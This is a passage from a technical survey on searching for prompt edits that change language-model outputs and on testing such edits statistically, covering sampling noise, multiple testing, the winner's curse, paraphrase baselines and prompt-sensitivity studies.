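Subtracting log 2 keeps the average a lower bound, because the mean of two positive estimates is at least half of the larger.

Trained searchers can find many kinds of unexpected behaviour. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, used automated techniques to elicit more than 1,300 patterns of it. However, finding a prompt doesn't show how often users will write one like it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines how likely each prompt is, then estimates the probability of a severe response. On ten open models, its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were feasible, but it did not validate estimates for much rarer behaviour.

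These prompts are also far from minimal edits. The investigator has no starting prompt and no reward for staying close to one, and Liang and colleagues classify its prompts as ones that shift the meaning. One could add a penalty for distance from a given prompt, or use an investigator to find a prompt and then mask parts of it to see which parts matter.

### Asking the model which edit would work

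The search that takes the least computation is to ask the model how its input would have to change to produce a different output. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, revised the question to get a specified different answer, and then answered the revised version.

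In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer became 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The middle columns give the percentage of edits that produced the specified answer, first in a new conversation and then in the conversation where the model had written the edit. The last column gives the average size of the edits that worked in a new conversation, as a percentage of the text's length.

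| Task | New conversation | Same conversation | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to grant a request, such as a loan | 90 | 77 | 30 |
| Predict whether a person earns over $50,000 | 67 | 99 | 9 |
| Classify the sentiment of financial tweets | 88 | 71 | 48 |
| Classify the sentiment of film reviews | 94 | 86 | 42 |
| Solve school maths problems | 13 | 61 | 5 |
| Say how two sentences are logically related | 87 | 69 | 38 |

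Every model did poorly on maths, with success rates of 0% to 13% in a new conversation. The much higher rate in the same conversation is misleading, because the specified answer is still in the context and the model may just repeat it. A suggested edit therefore needs to be tested in a new conversation. The one reasoning model in the study was not consistently better than others of similar size.

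The edits that worked were often large. For single-sentence film reviews, the average size ranged from 42% to 80% of the text, depending on the model. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues did not search for the smallest edit that worked, so we cannot tell how much of each change was unnecessary. But reversing the sentiment of a sentence often takes only a word or two, which suggests that many edits were much larger than necessary. A searcher can trim such an edit by undoing its changes one at a time and restoring only those needed for the edit to work.

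These tests used labels and numerical answers, and the models are now fairly old. The larger challenge is to explain behaviour that nobody specified in advance, in ordinary conversations.

### Testing explanations with new prompts

In the CHIVE pipeline, an AI agent tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by proposing and running prompt edits that should change the behaviour if the explanation is right. To keep the measurements comparable, the pipeline fixes one yes-or-no question about the behaviour at the start, and a separate model answers it for every response. Another judge then rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

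Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded cases in between. The gap is sensible because, with 30 responses per prompt, two batches from the same prompt can easily differ by 13 points when the rate is near 50%. When an agent recreated each edit from a short description as a further check, about 90% of the claims held up.

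This process started with 4,714 prompts and produced 1,294 usable claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,076 about the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger models having fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. They excluded behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, so the results provide little evidence about rare attributes such as toxicity.

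They used the claims to test whether looking inside a model helps predict an edit's effect. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either unaided or with one of three tools that describe the target model's internal activity. None of the tools helped. For Gemma, they changed the AUROC, the chance of ranking a random true claim above a random false one, by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. In one tool's descriptions, a judge found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit worked.

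The same tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers had trained an odd behaviour into the model. Such training leaves traces that don't come from the prompt, whereas an ordinary feature of the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour.

Language models are better at guessing causes. Karvonen and colleagues described four puzzling behaviours from an interpretability paper to two older Claude models and asked for their top five explanations. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three explanations in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the result supports having a model propose edits, as long as someone then tests them.

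Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. After training on CHIVE's results, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new claims about their own behaviour. Training them to write free-form explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with specific suggestions that were often wrong.

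*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused the pipeline with Qwen3.6-27B and obtained 4,520 training questions from 584 prompts. It sampled ten responses per version, which is reasonable for training data but too few to establish the effect of one edit.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. On this evidence, someone searching for prompt edits has no particular reason to ask the target model for suggestions, and may do better to ask the strongest model available.

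## Testing whether an edit does more than chance or a paraphrase

The shift an edit seems to cause may have another explanation, whichever method found the edit. Outputs with and without the edit may differ only because of random sampling, the search may have picked a candidate that scored well by chance, or the model may react just as strongly to any rewording of the same size. Each explanation needs its own check, and an edit can pass one check and fail another.

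### Comparing the shift with sampling noise

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether two sets of outputs differ by more than random sampling would explain. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps:

1. Sample $k$ outputs from the original prompt and $k$ from the edited one.
2. Compute an embedding for each output. Then compute the cosine similarity between every two original outputs, and between every original output and every edited one.
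3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Pool the $2k$ outputs, deal them at random into two groups of $k$, and repeat steps 2 and 3 as if the groups came from the two prompts. Do this many times.

If the edit has no effect, it makes no difference which prompt an output came from, so the real grouping should look like a random one. If $c$ of $B$ random groupings give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

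$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

For step 3, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Suppose a searcher samples three stories from each prompt. Any two stories from the same prompt have a similarity of 0.9, and any two from different prompts have a similarity of 0.5, so the divergence is 1. There are 20 ways to split the six stories into two labeled groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped produce a divergence this large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With five stories per prompt, the same perfect separation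 gives 2/252, or about 0.008.

The searcher has to shuffle the outputs, not the similarities, because the similarities are not independent. For example, an odd story has a low similarity to every other story. An earlier version of the method, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), assumed the similarities were interchangeable, and the 2025 version corrects this.

The test responds to any change in meaning, which may not be the change the searcher wants. An edit that moves the dog story from a farm to a city could pass the test without changing the story's sentiment. To test a specific attribute, the searcher can shuffle the scorer's marks between the two prompts' outputs and compare attribute rates. Trying every grouping of the marks is equivalent to Fisher's exact test.

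In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put a role such as "Act as a nurse" in front of a health question. They expected medical roles to change the answers little and roles such as a comedian or a child to change them more. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but the other roles did in five of eight tests. Smaller models did not follow this pattern. For instance, three of the medical roles significantly changed Gemma 2 9B's answers, and none of the other roles did.

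However, the result for medical roles depends on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the GPT-3.5 test with three other embedding models, the effects of all four medical roles became significant. These effects were small, at 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.48 for the comedian and the child. A searcher should choose the embedding model in advance and report the size of the shift as well as the p-value, since a sensitive test can detect effects too small to matter.

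Testing many edits requires a stricter significance threshold. At the 5% level, 20 edits with no effect will produce at least one significant result 64% of the time if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of edits, so each of the 20 needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. With $B$ random groupings, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(1+B)$, so reaching 0.0025 takes at least 399 groupings. These reuse the same outputs, so no new ones need to be generated.

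The correction also increases the number of outputs needed, but much more slowly than the number of edits. Under Rauba and colleagues' formula, an 80% chance of detecting a given effect requires about 1.9 times as many outputs per prompt when testing 20 edits as when testing one, and about 3.1 times as many when testing 1,000.

### Finding lucky candidates

A search that reports only its successes can easily mistake luck for an effect. Take PCE-1's rule that a masked word passes if fewer than five of ten outputs have the attribute. Suppose a headline's true attribute rate is 0.6 and masking any one word leaves it at 0.6. A word will still pass with probability

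$$\sum_{j=0}^{4} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,10-j} \approx 0.17.$$

If the headline has 15 such words, about 2.5 will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 93%. The number of false finds depends heavily on the starting rate, the threshold and the sample size:

| True rate | Outputs per version | Marked outputs allowed | Chance that a word with no effect passes | False finds among 15 words |
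|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 4 or fewer | 17% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 or fewer | 37% | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 49 or fewer | 1.7% | 0.3 |

The second row is relevant because the published results include words that only equalled the threshold. Even under the stricter rule, the search goes on to test pairs of the remaining words. There are about 70 pairs, each with the same 17% chance of passing. Unless it runs out of time, PCE-1 will therefore almost always return its full five explanations for a headline in which no word matters.

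Luck can also raise the starting score. Goethals and colleagues searched only headlines that had mostly led to right-leaning articles. A headline with a true rate of 0.6 will score 8 or more out of 10 about 17% of the time. When it does, its next score will probably be lower whether or not a word is masked.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the weaker results. OLMo has five explanations for the headline about RFK and Trump. Three reduced the count from 8 to 0, each with a p-value of 0.0007, and the other two reduced it to 1, each with a p-value of 0.0055. Because the headline has ten words, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.005, so only the first three pass.

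Holm's correction gives the same protection against false finds but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The thresholds for the fourth and fifth words are then 0.0071 and 0.0083, so all five words pass. These p-values may still be too small, because the starting score of 8 was probably part of why the headline was chosen.

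A more general remedy is to re-measure each find with fresh outputs, generated after the search has ended. Suppose the search of the 15-word headline returns three words. Sampling 100 new outputs for each of them and for the original prompt takes 400 outputs, whereas sampling every version that heavily from the start would take 1,600. A false find passes this second test only 1.7% of the time, so the expected number of false finds falls from 2.5 to about 0.04. The correction for multiple testing needs to cover only the three re-tested words, because the fresh outputs did not influence which words the search selected.

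Goethals and colleagues don't describe re-testing individual explanations in this way. Their comparison on new headlines similarly tested the 20 most influential words as a group, but it can't show which of those words seemed influential only by chance.

### How much a winning score overstates the shift

Fresh samples also correct the estimated size of the shift. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse it for systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the best version. When a search picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, the average overstatement is

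$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured shifts, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

As an invented example, take 16 rewordings whose true attribute rates are near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows how far the winner leads the average rewording, in percentage points:

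| Outputs per rewording | Apparent lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 100 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 400 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

With more outputs, the apparent lead shrinks but the true lead doubles, because the search is better at recognising the best rewording.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates a score by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those than on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The noise here comes mainly from the choice of questions rather than from random outputs, but selection inflates the score in the same way.

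They found the same problem in GEPA, a prompt optimiser that rewrites an instruction after examining its failures. With 16 validation questions, its scores showed a gain of 18.8 points at classifying bank customers' queries, but the real gain was 1.2. When GEPA started from an instruction that was already good, it reported a gain of 25.0 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

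In Hu and Tang's experiments, accepting only statistically significant improvements at each step of the search lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on a question-classification task. None of the stricter rules they tested reliably beat keeping whatever scored best. This suggests saving the strict test for the end of the search.

The final test needs a reasonably large sample. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a small gain.

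A searcher who cannot collect new data can split the existing data, choosing the best prompt on one half and scoring it on the other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, compared several ways of reporting the score of the best prompt from a search, using exam questions in maths and law. Choosing and scoring on the same questions gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score.

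Some of that gap is probably a real difference between prompts. Their reference weights every shortlisted prompt almost equally, so a winner that is truly better than the rest will score above it. Reusing the questions and averaging over ten random splits gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points apart, and that difference is probably closer to the bias from reuse than the full gap is.

Fresh samples do not correct a biased scorer. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing policies from historical data, where bias in the model that evaluates a policy remains even when every stage uses separate data. If a search has found a prompt wording whose outputs a toxicity classifier scores wrongly, the classifier will score new outputs wrongly too, so the searcher should also re-score them with a different scorer or read some of them.

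### Comparing the edit with a matched paraphrase

An edit that passes these checks very probably changes the outputs, but the intended change in meaning may not be the reason. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that every edit also changes the surface of the text. Replacing "male" with "female" in a medical case changes both a fact about the patient and the tokens the model processes. Causal inference researchers call this a compound treatment, and measuring its total effect does not show which part was responsible.

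Yang and colleagues test whether an edit changes the outputs more than a paraphrase that alters about the same share of tokens. The paraphrase serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. In one 58-token case, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, making up to 50 attempts to match each edit's share of changed tokens within half a percentage point.

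The paraphrases need to match the edit in size because larger paraphrases have larger effects. With Llama 3.1 8B, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% increased the rate of changed answers from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. If a heavy edit were compared with a light paraphrase, the edit's content would therefore seem to matter even if it had no effect.

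Yang and colleagues first tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam cases in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. They counted how often each kind of edit changed the model's answer:

| Model | Gender swap | Matched paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The excess over the paraphrases is 0.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one, though 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias without that comparison. The p-values imply margins of error of roughly 2.6 and 1.5 points, so the two results are compatible with each other and with a small effect of gender in both models.

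The same study then revisited MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that models react to gender and writing style. Four edits were tested: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and making the language more colourful. For each edit, two Llama 3.1 models answered three questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Comparing the edits with matched paraphrases on five measures of change gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple tests, only five were significant, all for colourful language with the 8-billion-parameter model.

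The same data show why testing an edit against sampling noise is not enough. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers significantly more than repeated sampling of the original prompt did. Only two of those also differed significantly from a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues caution that the paraphrase test uses different statistics and is stricter in other ways, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two.

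They also checked that the method can detect an obvious effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase.

A paraphrase baseline is just as useful for generated text. Goethals and colleagues effectively had one in their sentiment study, where they paraphrased randomly chosen sentences.

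### Measuring small and directional effects

The flip rate counts only changed answers, so it misses many real shifts. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer probabilities before and after each edit, and compare the results with those for the paraphrases. In their simulations, this method detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

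The calculation requires token probabilities and a short list of possible answers. For stories or articles, a searcher could instead sample outputs to estimate how often the attribute appears for each prompt, then compare the changes prompt by prompt, although this takes many more outputs.

The flip rate and the divergence don't show which way the answers moved. Suppose changing the gender in a biography to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.5 and changing it to male raises them by 0.5, while a paraphrase moves them by 0.5 in a random direction. The average size of the change is the same for gender changes and paraphrases, so a measure that ignores direction can't be used to distinguish the consistent effect of gender from the random effect of paraphrasing.

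Regression can detect that pattern. Yang and colleagues had two Qwen3 models decide whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. For biography $i$, they subtracted the log-odds of "professor" after a matched paraphrase from the log-odds after a gender swap, and fitted the difference with

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.5 for both models, with a p-value far below $10^{-20}$. Changing a biography to female therefore made "professor" less likely, as one would expect from the gender associations in the models' training text.

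The flip rate for the 32-billion-parameter model was only 0.7 percentage points higher after gender swaps than after paraphrases. The models' log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer. Regression thus gives clear evidence of a bias and shows that it is small in this task.

Ignoring direction may have hidden an effect in another of their experiments. They used DiscrimEval, 70 scenarios that each require a yes-or-no decision about a person. With Llama 3.1 70B, changing the person's stated race from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes they tested differed significantly from a matched paraphrase.

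The measures in that comparison ignore whether the answers moved towards "yes" or "no". Random effects of wording should largely cancel out over 70 scenarios, so a consistent shift of 1.00 is hard to attribute to wording unless the paraphrases also pushed most answers towards "yes". A test of signed changes could settle whether wording explains the shift. A prompt-edit search usually aims for a change in a particular direction from the start, such as fewer toxic outputs, so its final test should use signed changes too.

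### What a paraphrase cannot control for

Unlike a placebo, a paraphrase may contain some of the change being tested. If it slightly alters the meaning, it can have a real effect on the answers, which raises the baseline and makes the targeted edit look weaker. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean that they could not distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not that the edit had no effect. Their medical tests were also small, with only 100 patient descriptions in MedPerturb.

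Large edits are hard to match with paraphrases that change the same share of tokens. For gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target share. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% did, and the rest changed too few tokens. This gives the targeted edit an advantage, so the significant results for colourful language are less secure than they appear.

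The number of changed tokens is also only a rough measure of an edit's size. "Somewhat" and "female" may each be one token, but a doctor would pay far more attention to the second. When the edit masks a word, masking a different word is a closer comparison. A paraphrase is the wrong control because it leaves no gap.

### Giving the baseline an equal search

The baseline needs a further adjustment when a search has chosen the edit. Yang and colleagues fixed their edits in advance, so they could fairly compare each one with an ordinary paraphrase. But the best of 200 edits has an advantage over an unselected paraphrase. A fairer comparison is with the best paraphrase from an equally thorough search. This is an inference from how picking the best of many candidates favors a high score, not a finding from Yang and colleagues' experiments.

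Suppose that paraphrases shift a prompt's attribute rate by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a search over 200 targeted edits finds one that shifts it by 12 points. This result does not show that the edit's content had any special effect. Fewer than 1% of random paraphrases would shift the rate that much, but the best of 200 would shift it by about 14 points on average, and there is an 81% chance that at least one would shift it by more than 12.

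Trying 200 random paraphrases may still be too weak a baseline if the edit came from a more efficient search. Boix-Adsera and Tessler's combined paraphrases moved the log-odds much further than random ones did. Ideally, the edit search and the paraphrase search should use the same algorithm, number of model calls and scorer, and the searcher should re-measure both winners with fresh samples. A person should also check that the winning paraphrase keeps the original prompt's meaning.

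The tests needed depend on the claim. A developer who only wants fewer toxic replies needs to check the edit on fresh samples, but doesn't need to know whether it works through its meaning or its wording. An auditor who claims that a model treats women differently needs the paraphrase baseline and, if the example came from a search, an equally extensive search over paraphrases.

### A checking procedure

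1. Before the search, write down the scorer, the statistic, the direction of the intended shift and the smallest shift that would matter.
2. Run the search and record how many candidates it tried.
3. Choose no more than a few finalists. Sample fresh outputs from each one and from the original prompt, using enough to detect the smallest shift that matters.
4. Test each shift in the intended direction, and correct for the number of finalists. Check some of the outputs with a second scorer or by hand.
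5. To claim that the content of the edit caused the shift, run an equally thorough search over paraphrases of the original prompt. Read the winner to check its meaning, and measure it with fresh samples too.
6. Report the shifts from the fresh samples, the difference between the edit and the best paraphrase, and the margins of error. To claim that the edit works on other prompts, repeat the test on prompts that the search never used.

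## How prompt sensitivity studies bear on the search

To compare an edit with a simple rewording, a searcher needs to know how much rewording usually changes the outputs. Prompt sensitivity studies measure this by changing a prompt's wording or format while keeping its meaning, then recording how much the model's outputs or scores vary. Researchers mostly run these studies to find out whether they can trust benchmark scores, so they usually measure accuracy on exam questions rather than an attribute such as toxicity.

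### What the studies measure

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, test a model with several equivalent prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and report the spread,

$$\max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i),$$

where $m$ is a score for the outputs. They measured accuracy, but they point out that $m$ could also be toxicity, formality or length. Other studies report consistency, the share of questions that get the same answer under every wording, or the worst score in the set.

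Suppose six wordings of a laptop question lead to mentions of Apple in 40%, 44%, 48%, 52%, 56% and 60% of replies, a spread of 20 points. A searcher who starts from the 52% wording and wants more mentions can gain only 8 points within this set, because the other 12 points of the spread are below the starting wording. But the searcher can also write new versions of the 60% wording and continue from there, so the final gain may be larger than the spread.

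### Formats and kinds of rewording

Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of a prompt, such as its capitalisation, spacing and punctuation. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 76. In one task, a model had to label a passage with one of four kinds of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first format probably pushed the model towards one wrong label.

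These models are old, but the study also tested whether a series of small format changes steadily raises accuracy, which matters for any search. For 24 tasks, Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each differing from the previous one by a single change. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps in about 33% of chains, as it would if the three scores came in random order. If each change had its own fixed effect, two changes to different features would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time. Format effects therefore seem to interact heavily, unlike the mostly additive effects in *Model Hypnosis*. Noise from testing only 250 examples per format may explain some of the difference, as may the scoring, which counted an output as correct only if it began with the expected answer.

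In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) studied prompt wording. They took 120 tasks with 200 examples each and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite each task's instruction once for each of 26 types of linguistic change. Running the original instruction and its 26 rewrites on five models, ranging from Gemma 7B to Command R+ (104 billion parameters), gives 3.24 million combinations of model, prompt and example.

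Vocabulary changes produced the largest median gain in task performance (1.26%), followed by syntax changes (1.19%). Morphological changes, such as replacing "should" with "must", helped a great deal on some tasks and hurt on others. In summarisation, they improved Command R+'s performance by 23.6% but reduced Llama 3 8B's by 16.4%. No type of change helped consistently. Longer prompts, reordered words and larger vocabulary changes did not predict better or worse performance.

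Choosing the best version for each task gave a much larger gain, 21.1% for Llama 3 8B, which would put it ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model with its original prompts. Part of this gain may be luck, because it comes from picking the highest of 27 scores. Some of the successful rewordings also changed what the prompt said. One replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The new version lists the permitted answers, so it would probably help a person too.

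### Rewording the questions themselves

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded benchmark questions but left the instructions and answer options unchanged. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, then had 34 models answer all six wordings. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15–30% of the questions. Accuracy usually fell. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 on every benchmark.

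The lower accuracy may come partly from memory, since a model that saw the original questions in training has an advantage on that exact wording. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this, but they did not find a statistically significant link between a benchmark's age and the drop in accuracy. If a search starts from a famous prompt, that prompt may likewise not behave like an average wording of the same request.

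It is uncertain how many of the changed answers came from faulty paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues treat the steady rise in distinct answers with each added paraphrase as evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning. But the number of distinct answers can never fall when a wording is added, and a paraphrase that changed the question would raise it too. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which is risky for HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how an unfinished passage continues.

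Consistency is also a poor measure of quality on its own. Six of the weakest models had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, which suggests that they chose the same option whatever the question. A model that does this is perfectly consistent despite its low accuracy. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, however, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79.

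### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring errors. Automatic scoring often looks for an answer in a fixed form or compares the probabilities of the answer options. If a new template leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a scorer that accepts only the letter marks a correct answer wrong.

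To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates, and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a judge model that compared each answer's meaning with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives a range of 17 points for the judge's results, but 12 values that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

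The average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.92 on the same benchmark, the largest gain in the study. The starting value is 0.30 in the detailed results. The table compares the same models under both kinds of scoring. Its last column comes from people who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
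|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the usual scoring already accepted equivalent formulas, and using the judge made no difference. On GPQA Diamond, the rankings stayed unstable even with the judge. With only four models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so a few near-ties could account for much of the instability.

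*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that scores based on the probability of an answer's text depend on how the answer is phrased. Scoring the best paraphrase of each answer narrowed the gaps between English and Spanish results, even in open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

There is therefore good evidence that scoring exaggerates the sensitivity of benchmark averages, but the evidence is much weaker for single prompts, as the last column shows. Over all six benchmarks, the verdict changed under at least one template for 27% of questions. Little of this can be sampling noise, because the models always wrote their most likely next token. The average hardly moved because some answers became right while others became wrong, but changes can't cancel out this way when someone is searching for an edit to one prompt.

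Measurements of correctness are also unusually stable. If two laptop recommendations are both good answers but only one mentions Apple, a judge of correctness would give them the same mark. Hua and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about sentiment, political slant or brand mentions.

Measuring probabilities doesn't automatically avoid the problem, since the usual scoring they criticise includes comparing option probabilities. But their explanation depends on templates that change the form of the answer, so it applies less to *Model Hypnosis*, where the question and the permitted answers stayed fixed while an unrelated story changed.

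Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a different judge. But rewording a judge's instruction can also change its verdicts, as the section on measurement described. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorts such rewordings by six features, including how the instruction describes the judge's role and how it presents the criteria.

### Brand mentions and other open-ended attributes

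Lin and colleagues also compared the starting prompts from their synonym experiment with each other on the same six small models. Each product category had three to ten paraphrased prompts, and each societal topic had six to eight. The share of replies that mentioned a given brand differed between paraphrases by an average of 3.6 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the model. For societal topics, the average differences were 5.9 to 25.2 points. The largest differences were 100 and 99.8 points.

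It isn't clear whether the averages cover only the largest difference between any two prompts in a category, as the text describes, or the differences between every pair, as the plots seem to show. If they cover only the largest differences, two paraphrases chosen at random would typically differ by less.

The 100-point difference comes from the pressure-cooker prompts discussed earlier, which differ in their details as well as their wording. In another pair, one prompt asks for a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet traffic) with good privacy and security, and the other asks for one with strong encryption, reliable performance and ease of use. A shop assistant might reasonably recommend different products for these two requests.

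The scoring may also have contributed, because it counted only the first 64 tokens of each reply. The pressure-cooker prompt that scored 0% asks for "your preference", and a model that begins by explaining that it has no preferences may not name a brand within that limit. Scoring longer replies to the same two prompts would settle this.

Two studies from 2026 tested open-ended behaviour in current models and reached different results. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet. Three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry or means of movement, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The score runs from 0 to 10. They compared the original request with five rewordings written by hand, with 30 descriptions per model for the original and ten for each rewording. The averages over the ten models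 were:

| Word for the creature | Word for its home | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Creature | Alien planet (original prompt) | 4.10 |
| Creature | Another planet | 4.28 |
| Creature | Alien world | 4.34 |
| Creature | Alien planet (asks how it looks and lives) | 4.55 |
| Living being that evolved | Planet other than Earth | 5.50 |
| Organism | Planet other than Earth | 6.48 |

A model's score differed by a median of 1.21 points between two wordings. Sampling noise alone would produce a difference of about 0.5 or 0.6, judging by how much the descriptions varied under the original prompt. The "organism" wording raised every model's score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 4.26 to 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 3.07 to 4.10.

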